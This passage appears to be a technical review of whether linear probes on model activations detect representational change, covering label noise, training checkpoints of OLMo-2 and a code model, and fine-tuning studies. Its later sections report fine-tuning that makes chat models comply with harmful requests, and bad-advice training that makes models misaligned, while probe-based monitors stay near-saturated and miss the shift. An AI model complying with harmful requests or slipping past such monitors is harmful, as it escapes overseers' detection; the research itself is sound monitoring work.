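| All three lexicographers agreed | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Agreement score (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.74 |

These were unusually difficult examples, chosen because strong language models disagreed with the existing labels, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher. Some of the improvement is automatic, because merging any senses can only make answers match more often. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes, the agreement score rose by 0.09 on average, a little under half of the 0.20 rise with their own coarse senses. With three public sets of coarse senses, the score reached only 0.58 to 0.68. The gain in reliability therefore depends on which distinctions the coarse classes remove.

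Label errors make a probe less sensitive to shifts. Suppose a test set has two fine classes and a share *e* of its labels are wrong, independently of the probe's own mistakes. A probe with true accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

so any change in true accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a 10-point drop looks like a 6-point drop, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many examples.

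Errors in the training labels also lower accuracy. Philippov and colleagues used a language model to relabel a standard training set of 226,036 word senses, which changed 21% of the labels. They retrained three existing classifiers on the new labels, changing nothing else, and accuracy on a test set with its original human labels rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

Finally, checking many fine classes makes false alarms more likely. A researcher who checks each of 28 classes for a change, with a 5% false-positive rate per check, has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. Dividing the 5% by 28 brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but detecting the same change in any one class then takes about twice as many examples. Comparing every pair of classes would take 378 checks, and testing several layers would multiply that number. A researcher can avoid most of these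 extra checks by choosing the one or two distinctions that matter before looking at the data.

### Why a difference between layers is not a shift over time

None of these experiments includes the kind of representational change that someone monitoring a model would want to detect. The relabelling study and the recovery of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each used one fixed set of activations, so they show what probes trained on different labels can extract, but not whether a probe would detect a change. In the ImageNet and speech experiments, the representations do change, but between the layers of a single network.

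The researchers also refit the probes at every layer in those two experiments, whereas a monitor usually uses a frozen probe. A frozen probe could not be applied to every layer of ResNet152, because the number of activations differs between layers.

Changes between layers may also be much larger and more predictable in direction than those an update causes. In an image classifier, the later layers separate the object categories because training rewards it. An update to a language model may barely move the activations, as with the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos dropped, or may move them in directions unrelated to the probe's classes.

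Unlike a later layer, an update can also add information. The updated model recomputes its activations from the input, so a given layer may keep information that the old version discarded. To find out whether probes with finer classes detect such changes sooner, a researcher has to run the same inputs through the same layer at different times and apply both sets of classes each time.

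## Experiments that follow a model through training

Training checkpoints make such a comparison possible. They also allow a test of an older theory that networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. If so, a probe for a broad distinction should stop detecting change earlier in training than a probe for a narrower one.

### Why broad distinctions might come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. The network has two weight matrices and no nonlinear steps. Its internal representation of an item *x* is h = W₁x, and its prediction is W₂h. If training starts from small random weights, the result depends on the table of correlations between items and properties, which splits into separate patterns:

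Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* gives every item a number, for example positive for animals and negative for plants, and the matching *u* does the same for properties. The singular value *s* is the strength of the pattern.

Saxe and colleagues proved that the network learns each pattern separately. The learned strength a(t) rises along an S-shaped curve from a small starting value a₀ to *s*:

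a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here τ sets the speed of learning. The network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is both the starting strength and the gap remaining at the end. It therefore learns a pattern twice as strong in roughly half the time. With a single weight matrix, the time is τ ln(s/ε), and the network learns all the patterns at almost the same time.

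Broad distinctions tend to be stronger because more properties correlate with them. Suppose a canary and a salmon share one property (they move), an oak and a rose share another (they have roots), and each item also has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. The singular value for animals against plants is then √3 times the one for canary against salmon, so the network takes about 1.7 times as long to learn the finer distinction. After it has learned the broad distinction but before it has learned the finer one, it treats a salmon much like a canary and partly predicts that salmon can fly.

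In the internal representation, an item's coordinate along each pattern is √a(t) times its entry in *v*. Once a(t) reaches *s*, animals and plants stop moving apart, and later learning separates canaries from salmon along a new, perpendicular axis, as in the earlier two-axis example. Both the margin and the accuracy of a coarse probe would then stop changing, and only a probe with finer classes could detect the later learning.

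However, the order of learning depends on a pattern's strength, not directly on its breadth. Saxe and colleagues show that if birds and fish tend to have opposite properties, the distinction between them strengthens and the broader one weakens, so the network can learn the narrower one first. They also show that in noisy data the network never learns a category with too few items and properties, so a probe for that category would have nothing to detect.

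### Language models follow this order only loosely

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the theory to models that predict the next word. In their version, the table records which words can follow which contexts. Their proof assumes a squared-error loss and at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, neither of which is true of language models. In a small experiment with an ordinary transformer, the broad classes of animals and plants appeared by the 20th pass through the data. Finer classes, such as things that live in water, appeared between the 40th and the 200th.

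Evidence from larger models is less clear. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components that are each active on few inputs, and sorted 100 components per checkpoint by what activated them. Components for single tokens became more common first, followed by components for groups of related words. Narrow components therefore seem to come before broad ones, though a common word may simply be a stronger pattern than a loose group of synonyms.

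Some distinctions also emerge so close together that their order does not matter much. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), linear probes for 35 categories of words became usable between steps 128 and 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, 19 of them at the same checkpoint, step 256.

The number of classes also does not predict which probe levels off last. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed 290 checkpoints from five BERT training runs of two million steps each. Probes for part of speech, with dozens of classes, and for topic, with 20, came within 10% of their final scores in the first 10,000 steps. The score of a two-class sentiment probe rose slightly again after 100,000 steps.

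### Four probes on one training run

Reblitz-Richardson's study comes closest to testing harder classes over time. Its moral probe, discussed earlier, levelled off while training continued. The study follows OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000 at intervals of 1,000. This covers about 76 billion of the roughly 2.2 trillion tokens the finished model was trained on.

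Reblitz-Richardson built four sets of sentence pairs and trained a linear probe on each, at every layer and every checkpoint, after averaging the activations over all the tokens in a sentence:

- **Single-word moral:** 240 pairs in which one word makes the sentence morally loaded, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
- **Sentiment:** 210 pairs with a positive or a negative adjective, such as "excellent" or "terrible" food.
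- **Compositional moral:** 200 pairs in which mild words change the moral meaning of the same action, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger.
- **Syntax:** 210 pairs of a correct sentence and an ungrammatical one, often with two words swapped.

The table gives each probe's accuracy averaged over the model's 16 layers. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

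| Probe | Step at which accuracy reached 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word moral | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The compositional probe's figures are averages over four random splits of the data, in which accuracy reached 0.70 between steps 4,000 and 7,000. The other probes had one split each.

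The harder, compositional moral probe registered change for longer. At step 4,000 it was still below 0.70, while the single-word probe had reached 0.94. But the compositional probe soon levelled off too, though it was not saturated. The model may represent the distinction no better than that, or averaging over tokens may discard information a probe would need. Averaging over layers also lowers the figure, since a probe at layer 7 of the finished model reached 0.86 on the same kind of sentences. Reblitz-Richardson suggests repeating the experiment on larger models to find out whether the model or the probe sets the limit.

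### Are the slower probes finer, or only harder?

The probes reached 0.70 in exactly the order of the last column. The more a probe could achieve from individual words, the earlier it got there. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the timing therefore can't distinguish the learning of compositional meaning from the difficulty of the vocabulary.

A different test does show that the compositional probe relies on more than words. The 200 pairs fall into four constructions, where the moral meaning depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. On the finished model, the probe scored 0.85 on average, against 0.60 for a classifier limited to words. During early training, the probe's score rose from 0.55 at the start to 0.78 at step 5,000 and about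 0.82 at step 9,000, then stayed close to that level.

So the model learned to combine words into a moral meaning, and the compositional probe detected some of that learning after the single-word probe had levelled off. But this is not quite evidence about granularity, because the two probes use different sentences and neither label set is a finer version of the other. The single-word probe separates morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, while the compositional probe separates moral sentences from immoral ones. A test of granularity would label the same sentences both coarsely and finely.

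In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson split the single-word pairs into six moral themes and trained a separate probe for each. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer by step 3,000, though each was tested on only 16 sentences. As in the similar experiment described in the first section, narrowing the topic did not prevent saturation.

### Critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson's main proposal is to keep the saturated probe and ask how much noise it takes to break it. The procedure has three steps:

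1. Train a probe on a layer's activations as usual.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations, and measure the probe's accuracy again.
3. Raise σ through the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The first value at which accuracy falls below 0.6 is the layer's critical noise.

For a linear probe, critical noise summarises the margins. The noise along the weight vector *w* has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so an example at a distance *m* on the correct side of the boundary stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example had the same margin, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when σ was about four times that margin. Critical noise can therefore change while accuracy stays at its ceiling (see the section on distance from the boundary).

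In OLMo-2, the single-word probe's accuracy stayed level between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but its critical noise, averaged over the layers, fell from 18.3 to 4.7. At step 36,000, the probe tolerated about seven times as much noise in the late layers as in the early ones. It seemed to be growing more fragile long after its accuracy had levelled off, especially in the early layers.

### Most of that movement was a change of scale

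Margins have the same units as the activations. If training shrinks every activation in a layer to a quarter of its size, every margin and the critical noise shrink by the same factor. But the classes overlap no more than before, and a refit probe can be just as accurate.

In a later version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson tested for this by dividing each layer's activations by their root-mean-square size, retraining the probes and adding noise on the new scale. The table compares the two measures after accuracy levelled off.

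| Critical noise | Start of the period | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word probe, raw | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Single-word probe, normalised | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Compositional probe, raw | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Compositional probe, normalised | 4.1 | 5.9 |

Normalising removed the decline for both probes. The single-word probe's rise of 1.2 is about what one of the 16 layers would produce by moving from 10 to 30 on the grid. Normalising also removed most of the difference between layers. Activations in the late layers are about eight times as large as in the early ones, but after normalisation the late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat even this twofold gap as a real difference in robustness, because layers also differ in how their activations spread across directions.

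For the compositional probe, the raw decline met a criterion fixed in advance and appeared in the average of four random splits, with little variation between them. However, every split contained the same error, so averaging did not remove it.

The activations did shrink, but a researcher can detect that by measuring their length, without a probe. The flat accuracy curve was a better summary than the raw critical noise of how well the model separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. These results don't show whether the direction of the distinction turned during this period, because Reblitz-Richardson refit the probes at every checkpoint.

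### Three corpora with nearly equal accuracy

A second experiment tested whether critical noise can distinguish models that accuracy cannot. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the checkpoint from step 1,000 separately on three texts: fairy tales and fables with moral themes, repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writings by Darwin as a control. After fine-tuning, the single-word probe's best-layer accuracy was 0.740 for the tales and 0.750 for both the statements and the Darwin writings.

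The critical noise differed more. On an older grid that stopped at 10, it averaged 7.38 for the tales, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the statements. Of the 16 layers, 10 were fragile with the statements, compared with 6 or 7 with the other texts. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the repetitive statements as templates, which left it with narrow margins in many layers.

Scale affects this comparison too, because the model trained on the statements had activations that were about 10% smaller on average. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment in a re-analysis and calculated the critical noise directly from the margins, without a grid. The raw gap between the tales and the statements was 1.34, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.47. After normalisation, the gap was 0.44, about a third as large, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

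Part of that drop is only a change of units, because normalisation divides every figure by the typical activation size, which was 2.2 to 2.5. The statements model's critical noise was 29% and 37% lower than that of the other two models before normalisation, and 22% and 27% lower afterwards. Scale therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the proportional gap. The remaining difference is moderate, with an interval that barely excludes zero, and it comes from one training run per text. Other passages in the paper still describe the comparison as free of scale effects, which the re-analysis contradicts.

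The equal accuracies are also weak evidence. They correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers out of 96 test sentences, a difference of one sentence, and each has a standard error of more than 4 points. The probes were also far from their ceiling at 0.75. If the texts changed the moral representation, the change may not have shown up in accuracy because the test set was small. A larger test set might have been enough to detect it without critical noise or finer classes.

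### A finer contrast that saturates at once

A model trained on code gives the clearest evidence against finer classes as a general remedy. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used generated Python snippets to study checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B from 4.2 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. For each element of the language, such as the "for" that starts a loop, one set of snippets has the word in that role, and the other has the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment or as part of a name. A linear probe must use the activations at that word to tell the two sets apart.

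Wilam also tried a harder contrast, in which the probe had to distinguish a Python "for" that starts a loop from one inside a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list or similar collection. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Untrained | 4.2 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, word in its role or elsewhere | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
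| Accuracy, two roles of one word | 0.68–0.75 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Margin, word in its role or elsewhere | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

Accuracy on both the first, coarser contrast and the finer one had saturated by the earliest trained checkpoint, after 0.2% of training. AUROC was no more sensitive, with a median of 1.000 for the first contrast at every trained checkpoint. The finer probe may have taken longer than the coarse one to saturate before that checkpoint, but accuracy on either contrast barely changed over the remaining 99.8% of training.

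The two roles are easy to tell apart from the surrounding text, even if they are close in grammar. A loop's "for" opens a statement, while a comprehension's "for" follows an expression, so the model can distinguish them using little more than the preceding token. Only about a quarter of the neurons that respond most to "for" in one role are also among those that respond most to it in the other. Classes that seem similar to a person can therefore be far apart in activation space, and a probe that contrasts them will saturate just as a coarse one does. A researcher who wants a more sensitive probe has to measure how close the classes are in the activations.

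The surrounding code may also have made the task easier for some of these probes. Wilam tried to make it the same for both sets of snippets but did not manage this for eight kinds of statement, including loops. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, but that control does not rule out a cue that differs between the sets.

The margin kept changing while accuracy stayed the same. Between 4.2 and 84 billion tokens, it rose for 128 of the 164 elements tested. It then fell for 149 of the 164, ending only 7% above its value at the first trained checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last trained checkpoints would have missed most of this change. Wilam reports the margin in the probe's own units, so a change of scale could explain some of the rise and fall, as it did in OLMo-2.

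### Which neurons respond

Wilam's alternative to a probe is the calibrated concept profile, which gives one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons (here, the hidden units of its feed-forward networks). It uses the same two sets of snippets as the probe and no finer classes:

1. Record each neuron's activation at the chosen word in every snippet.
2. Divide by the neuron's usual spread in ordinary code, measured on similar tokens at similar positions.
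3. Subtract the average for the word elsewhere from the average for the word in its role.
4. Repeat with newly generated surroundings, to find out how much the result varies by chance.

The element's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest values. In a trained model, the sets of carriers from the two rounds of snippets overlap by about 84%, compared with 5% for two random sets of that size. Even between checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart, the profile typically changed by several times the difference between the two rounds.

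*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) uses the same method to follow 169 language elements through training. None had settled on a fixed set of carriers by the end. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the share of carriers replaced beyond the 16% expected by chance fell from 40% after 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end. To check that the method could have recognised a stable set, Wilam planted artificial settling points in the data. The method detected more than 99% of the abrupt ones, but none of the gradual ones that began at a trillion tokens or later.

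The model's behaviour had mostly stopped changing by 84 billion tokens. For 16 elements, the grammar constrains what comes next; for example, a colon must end the first line of a loop. The model's loss at such positions was flat after 84 billion tokens in 20 of 24 series of measurements, but its dependence on the neurons that were carriers at the time kept growing. At 4.2 billion tokens, switching off these neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.06 nats more than switching off random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. By the end, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers, and switching off that old set had no clearly greater effect than switching off a random set.

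The profile revealed this large change without splitting the classes, whereas a probe with 99.9% accuracy did not detect it. The profile is more sensitive because it keeps the difference for every neuron instead of reducing the activations to one decision. But it also measures something different from the main probes, which read the residual stream. Different neurons can add the same vector to that stream, so the carriers could change without changing the activations the probes read. Wilam also refit the probes at each checkpoint, so their steady accuracy does not show that a frozen probe would have stayed accurate.

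The profile also depends on the scale used. During training, the response grew for 144 of the 169 elements when measured against each neuron's usual spread, but shrank for 148 in raw units, because the usual spread shrank faster than the response. Normalising therefore made a shrinking response look like a growing one, whereas in OLMo-2 it removed an apparent loss of robustness. Researchers have to decide whether they want to know how large a response is, which requires raw units, or how much it stands out, which requires normalised ones.

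Other choices also matter. With cruder definitions of a neuron's usual spread, the carrier sets overlapped the original ones by only 73% to 87%. Wilam also describes an early version of the analysis in which twelve elements seemed to settle at the same moment, only because the last checkpoints were compared with closer neighbours.

These results come from one model, one training run and generated Python. Wilam cites a similar finding for English, in which the parts of Pythia's attention modules that handle subject-verb agreement kept changing after accuracy had settled by step 2,000.

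The reason the carriers keep changing is uncertain. Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves the model among them. Consistent with this, 57% of the neurons that left a carrier set later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set. If this explanation is right, much of what the profile detects makes no difference to the model's behaviour. If researchers used the profile as an alarm, it would go off between almost any two checkpoints unless they first measured how much the carriers normally change while behaviour stays the same.

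## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour while the probed class stays readable

In Wilam's code model, the neurons that responded to each language element kept changing after the model's behaviour had mostly settled. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, changing a model's behaviour a great deal while a probe's score stays the same. The most detailed example comes from Cao and colleagues, whose harmfulness probe appeared in the first section. They asked why chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data. Such a model may no longer represent the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent it but refuse less anyway.

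### Weaker refusals, same separation

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets: three of general or coding instructions with answers, one of school maths problems and one of medical exam questions. Most of the 138 runs used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model's weights, for 200 steps. Eighteen runs trained all the weights.

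To measure behaviour, the study gave every model 288 harmful requests and had a language model label each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. A second language model agreed with the first on whether the model had complied for 98% of the answers, but no human checked the labels. Most of the increase in compliance came from the instruction datasets. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on instructions, and at most 1.4% after training on maths or medicine. The study counts a rise in compliance of at least 10 percentage points as weakened refusal, and found this in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models.

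The probes read two positions. One is the last token of the request. The other is the last token of the chat template, the formatting that ends the user's turn and hands over to the assistant. At that token, the model computes the first word of its answer. In the original models, AUROC was saturated, at 0.998 or higher at both positions. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the classes were:

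d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

They divided each fine-tuned model's d′ by the original model's and called the ratio retention. A retention of 1 means the classes are as well separated as they were before fine-tuning. The table gives medians.

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
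|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen linear | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refit linear | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Request length, frozen linear | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The separation remained at the end of the request, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, however, the frozen probe lost more than 60% of its separation in the models with weakened refusal. The more a model's compliance rose, the less separation the probe retained there, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models.

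AUROC shows little of this loss. If two normally distributed classes start 8 standard deviations apart, a retention of 0.38 leaves them 3 apart, but AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.984. This fits the high AUROC reported for this position in the first section.

### Why the position matters

The probes at the two positions were trained on the same labels but seem to detect different things. Cao and colleagues tested the original models' probes on harmful requests from new sources and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The probes at the end of the template flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of OR-Bench-Hard. Those at the end of the request flagged only 1–6% of OR-Bench-Hard, but just 27–51% of the harmful requests.

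The template probe therefore seems to detect the model's inclination to refuse. Its training labels could hardly have distinguished this from harmfulness, because most of the original models refused nearly all the harmful requests and presumably answered nearly all the harmless ones. "Harmful" and "about to refuse" were almost the same class until fine-tuning separated them.

Fine-tuning trains the model to begin its answers differently, so some change at the template's last token is expected. Cao and colleagues therefore also trained a probe for whether a request was long or short. This probe lost separation too, but the loss matched refusal behaviour less closely. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less harmfulness separation than every version that kept its refusals. Length separation showed this ordering in only two models. The harmfulness probe also tracked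 behaviour when the type of training data was a misleading guide to it. Training on maths problems weakened refusal in one model, OLMo-2-13B, and its harmfulness retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA run.

Activations at the end of the request moved even though the probe's score there stayed steady. In the models with weakened refusal, the typical activation at that token moved by 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, compared with 0.31 where refusal was intact. The score stayed steady because the two classes remained equally far apart along the probe's direction.

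The models with weakened refusal also retained less of the separation when both the harmful and the ordinary requests came from new sources, with retention of 0.84 at the end of the request. On those requests, even the original models' probes had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96, so differences between the sources had contributed to the near-perfect scores on the main dataset.

### What refitting recovers

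At the end of the template, refitting the probe raised retention from 0.38 to 0.67, recovering a little under half of the lost separation. That part of the information was still present but in a different direction. A linear probe could not recover the rest. At the end of the request, refitting made no difference.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) had found similar ambiguities in BERT and two related models in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. After they fine-tuned the models to judge grammar, a refit probe for swapped words improved by about 5 points in the upper layers of BERT and RoBERTa when it read only the first token, whose activation stands for the whole sentence. It improved by less than 2 points when it read the average over all tokens. In RoBERTa, the first token had begun to draw on more of the sentence, so much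 of the gain probably came from moving information to that position rather than from new grammatical knowledge. After fine-tuning on sentiment, probe accuracy fell by as much as 7 points, and Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or just no longer linearly separable.

### What finer classes might have shown

Cao and colleagues trained no probe on a finer distinction than harmful versus harmless, but they did compare the frozen probe's scores for harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with and those it still refused. The scores are scaled so that the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. At the end of the template, the median score was 0.39 for the requests the fine-tuned model complied with and 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it complied with scored 0.95, close to the refused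 ones.

Three requests to Llama-3.1-8B show how much individual cases vary after training on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets.

| Request | Score at end of request | Score at end of template | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | complies |
| How to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | stock refusal |
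| How to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | declines with a warning |

Across models, the score at the end of the template separated complied-with requests from refused ones with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96. The original model's scores on the same requests gave an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68, so most of the requests had not been borderline before. As in the earlier one-axis example, a two-class probe detected a distinction within one of its classes, provided that its continuous score was read at the right token.

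Whether a probe trained on "will comply" versus "will refuse" would have done better can only be inferred, and such a probe would have been hard to train. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 2 of the 288 harmful requests, so there would have been almost no examples of one class before the update. Flat refusals and deflections would make a more workable pair, and the bacteria request suggests that a model may give answers like these on its way to complying. At the end of the request, a probe trained on different kinds of harm might detect some of the movement that the two-class probe missed, but only if the activations moved along the differences between those kinds.

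The nearest test of a closer contrast does not support using finer classes. It used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. In the models with weakened refusal, the frozen probe's median retention at the end of the template was 0.80 on XSTest and 0.38 on the main dataset, so the proportional loss was smaller on the closer contrast. This is possibly because the original models were already inclined to refuse many of the safe XSTest prompts, which would have left less separation to lose. The probe was also trained on the broad contrast, and one trained on prompts like those in XSTest might behave differently.

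Older work on BERT provides a better case for finer labels. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured the distances between clusters of activations with different labels. Fine-tuning on a task usually pushed that task's clusters apart but largely preserved their arrangement. Even in the upper layers, the distances before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

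They then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one class, and examined 40 finer classes for what a preposition means in context. All 40 moved closer to their nearest neighbour, and a refit probe's accuracy on them fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. Zhou and Srikumar report coarse-task results for a smaller BERT model, where the same kind of fine-tuning changed part-of-speech accuracy only from 94.3% to 94.4%. The comparison is inexact because the models differ, but the results are what one would expect if training on a coarse distinction weakens the finer ones within it. In that case, a coarse probe would be unlikely to detect the change.

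### Behaviour changes fast, representations slowly

Harmfulness was still readable at the end of the request after 200 training steps, but it might not be after far more. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed models for up to 10 million steps, using sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with a pair of lower-level symbols, and repeats this until there are 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six interchangeable expansions.

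After training a small transformer on this grammar, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and continued training on what was left. They tracked two things:

- **Behaviour:** how often the model's own sequences used a deleted expansion.
- **Representation:** how accurately a linear probe with 24 classes could identify a symbol from one of its deleted expansions. They refit the probe at each checkpoint, but only on sequences without deleted expansions. It could therefore succeed only if the model represented deleted and kept expansions of a symbol alike.

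The model soon almost stopped producing the deleted expansions, but the probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% for orders of magnitude more steps before it declined.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. In *t* steps, a weight moves a distance proportional to ηt if successive updates push it the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. When Luo and colleagues tripled the learning rate, behaviour changed about three times as fast and the representations decayed about nine times as fast, as expected if a steady gradient drives the behaviour and accumulated noise erodes the representations.

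Two further tests support that explanation. Changing the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already improbable did not affect the slow decay. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the decay and, when the pull was strong enough, prevented it.

The same order appeared in natural language. A 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French, then on English alone, mostly stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after that. This deterioration was measured by the similarity between a sentence's activation and that of a shuffled copy, rather than with a probe. The similarity rises when the model no longer encodes the sentence's meaning.

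With 24 classes, the grammar probe was as insensitive to the change in behaviour as the harmfulness probe was at the end of the request. Its classes recorded which symbol was present, whereas fine-tuning first changed which expansion of that symbol the model would produce. A finer probe could classify expansions as kept or deleted. Luo and colleagues did not train one, but their results suggest that it would have little to distinguish at first, because the model represented the interchangeable expansions almost identically. Its accuracy should then rise as those representations drifted apart, so it would probably detect the slow drift but not the fast change in behaviour.

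Cao and colleagues found a different order at the end of the template. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This is compatible with the late change in the grammar experiment, because the 24-class probe there measured how the model interprets what it has already read, whereas the model prepares its output at the template's last token.

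### Did the activations move, or did the probe?

If each model is read with its own refit probe, a difference in scores can come from the activations or from the probe. To separate the two, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied both probes to both models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character as figures such as Charles Darwin and trained true-or-false probes on the original and on each role-playing version. The table gives the average logit over 14,400 statements and 30 characters, with higher values meaning "more true".

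| | Original model's probe | Role-playing model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's activations | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Role-playing model's activations | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Changing only the activations lowers the average score by 0.35, and changing only the probe lowers it by 0.43. Using each model's own probe gives a drop of 0.72, at least half of which comes from replacing the probe. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so even nearly parallel probes can give different average scores. Because the averages pool true and false statements, they can be used to detect an overall shift but not to tell whether the two classes moved closer together.

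To measure belief more directly, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then scored false claims that a character's contemporaries believed, such as the claim that an aether carries light. Role-play training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the models took on the character's identity in 98% of answers. When challenged, the models defended such claims only 14% of the time.

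Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned well beyond medicine, had a much larger effect. It turned the truth direction by 55 to 70 degrees in three models. Statements denying historical atrocities moved towards "true" by 0.16 to 0.41 on the probe refitted to each model and by 0.48 to 0.53 on the frozen probe. The activations had therefore moved along the original truth direction, and refitting hid part of that movement.

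The misaligned models' own truth probes were still about as accurate as the original models'. Grouping the test statements more finely exposed the shift. In Llama, scores for denials of atrocities rose by 0.29, while scores for plain factual errors rose by 0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the two-class probe and reported its scores separately for 13 topics. This takes much less effort than training a 13-class probe, and it works when the shift runs along the direction the probe already measures.

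Some finer distinctions need their own direction. A separate probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods a character would have believed from ones the character would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), as in the earlier two-axis example, and the truth probe gave both kinds of falsehood similar scores. Sturgeon and colleagues used the second direction as a control, to check that shifts in truth scores weren't only shifts in topic. They didn't track scores along it during fine-tuning, so we don't know whether it would have detected role-play sooner.

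Even with a fixed direction, the result can depend on the scale. In a more intensive form of character training, believed falsehoods rose relative to rejected ones by 0.04 on Llama's frozen probe and by 0.20 on each trained model's own probe. Keeping the original direction but resetting the 0 and 1 points on the trained model gave a rise of 0.39. This near-tenfold increase over the frozen probe's figure suggests that true and false statements had moved much closer together along the original direction. If so, resetting the scale would also magnify small differences.

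### A readable class may not be one the model uses

None of these probe scores establishes that the model uses what the probe reads, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. One way to test for use is to remove the probe's direction from the activations during generation. If ŵ is that direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and the model's behaviour should change if it depended on that component.

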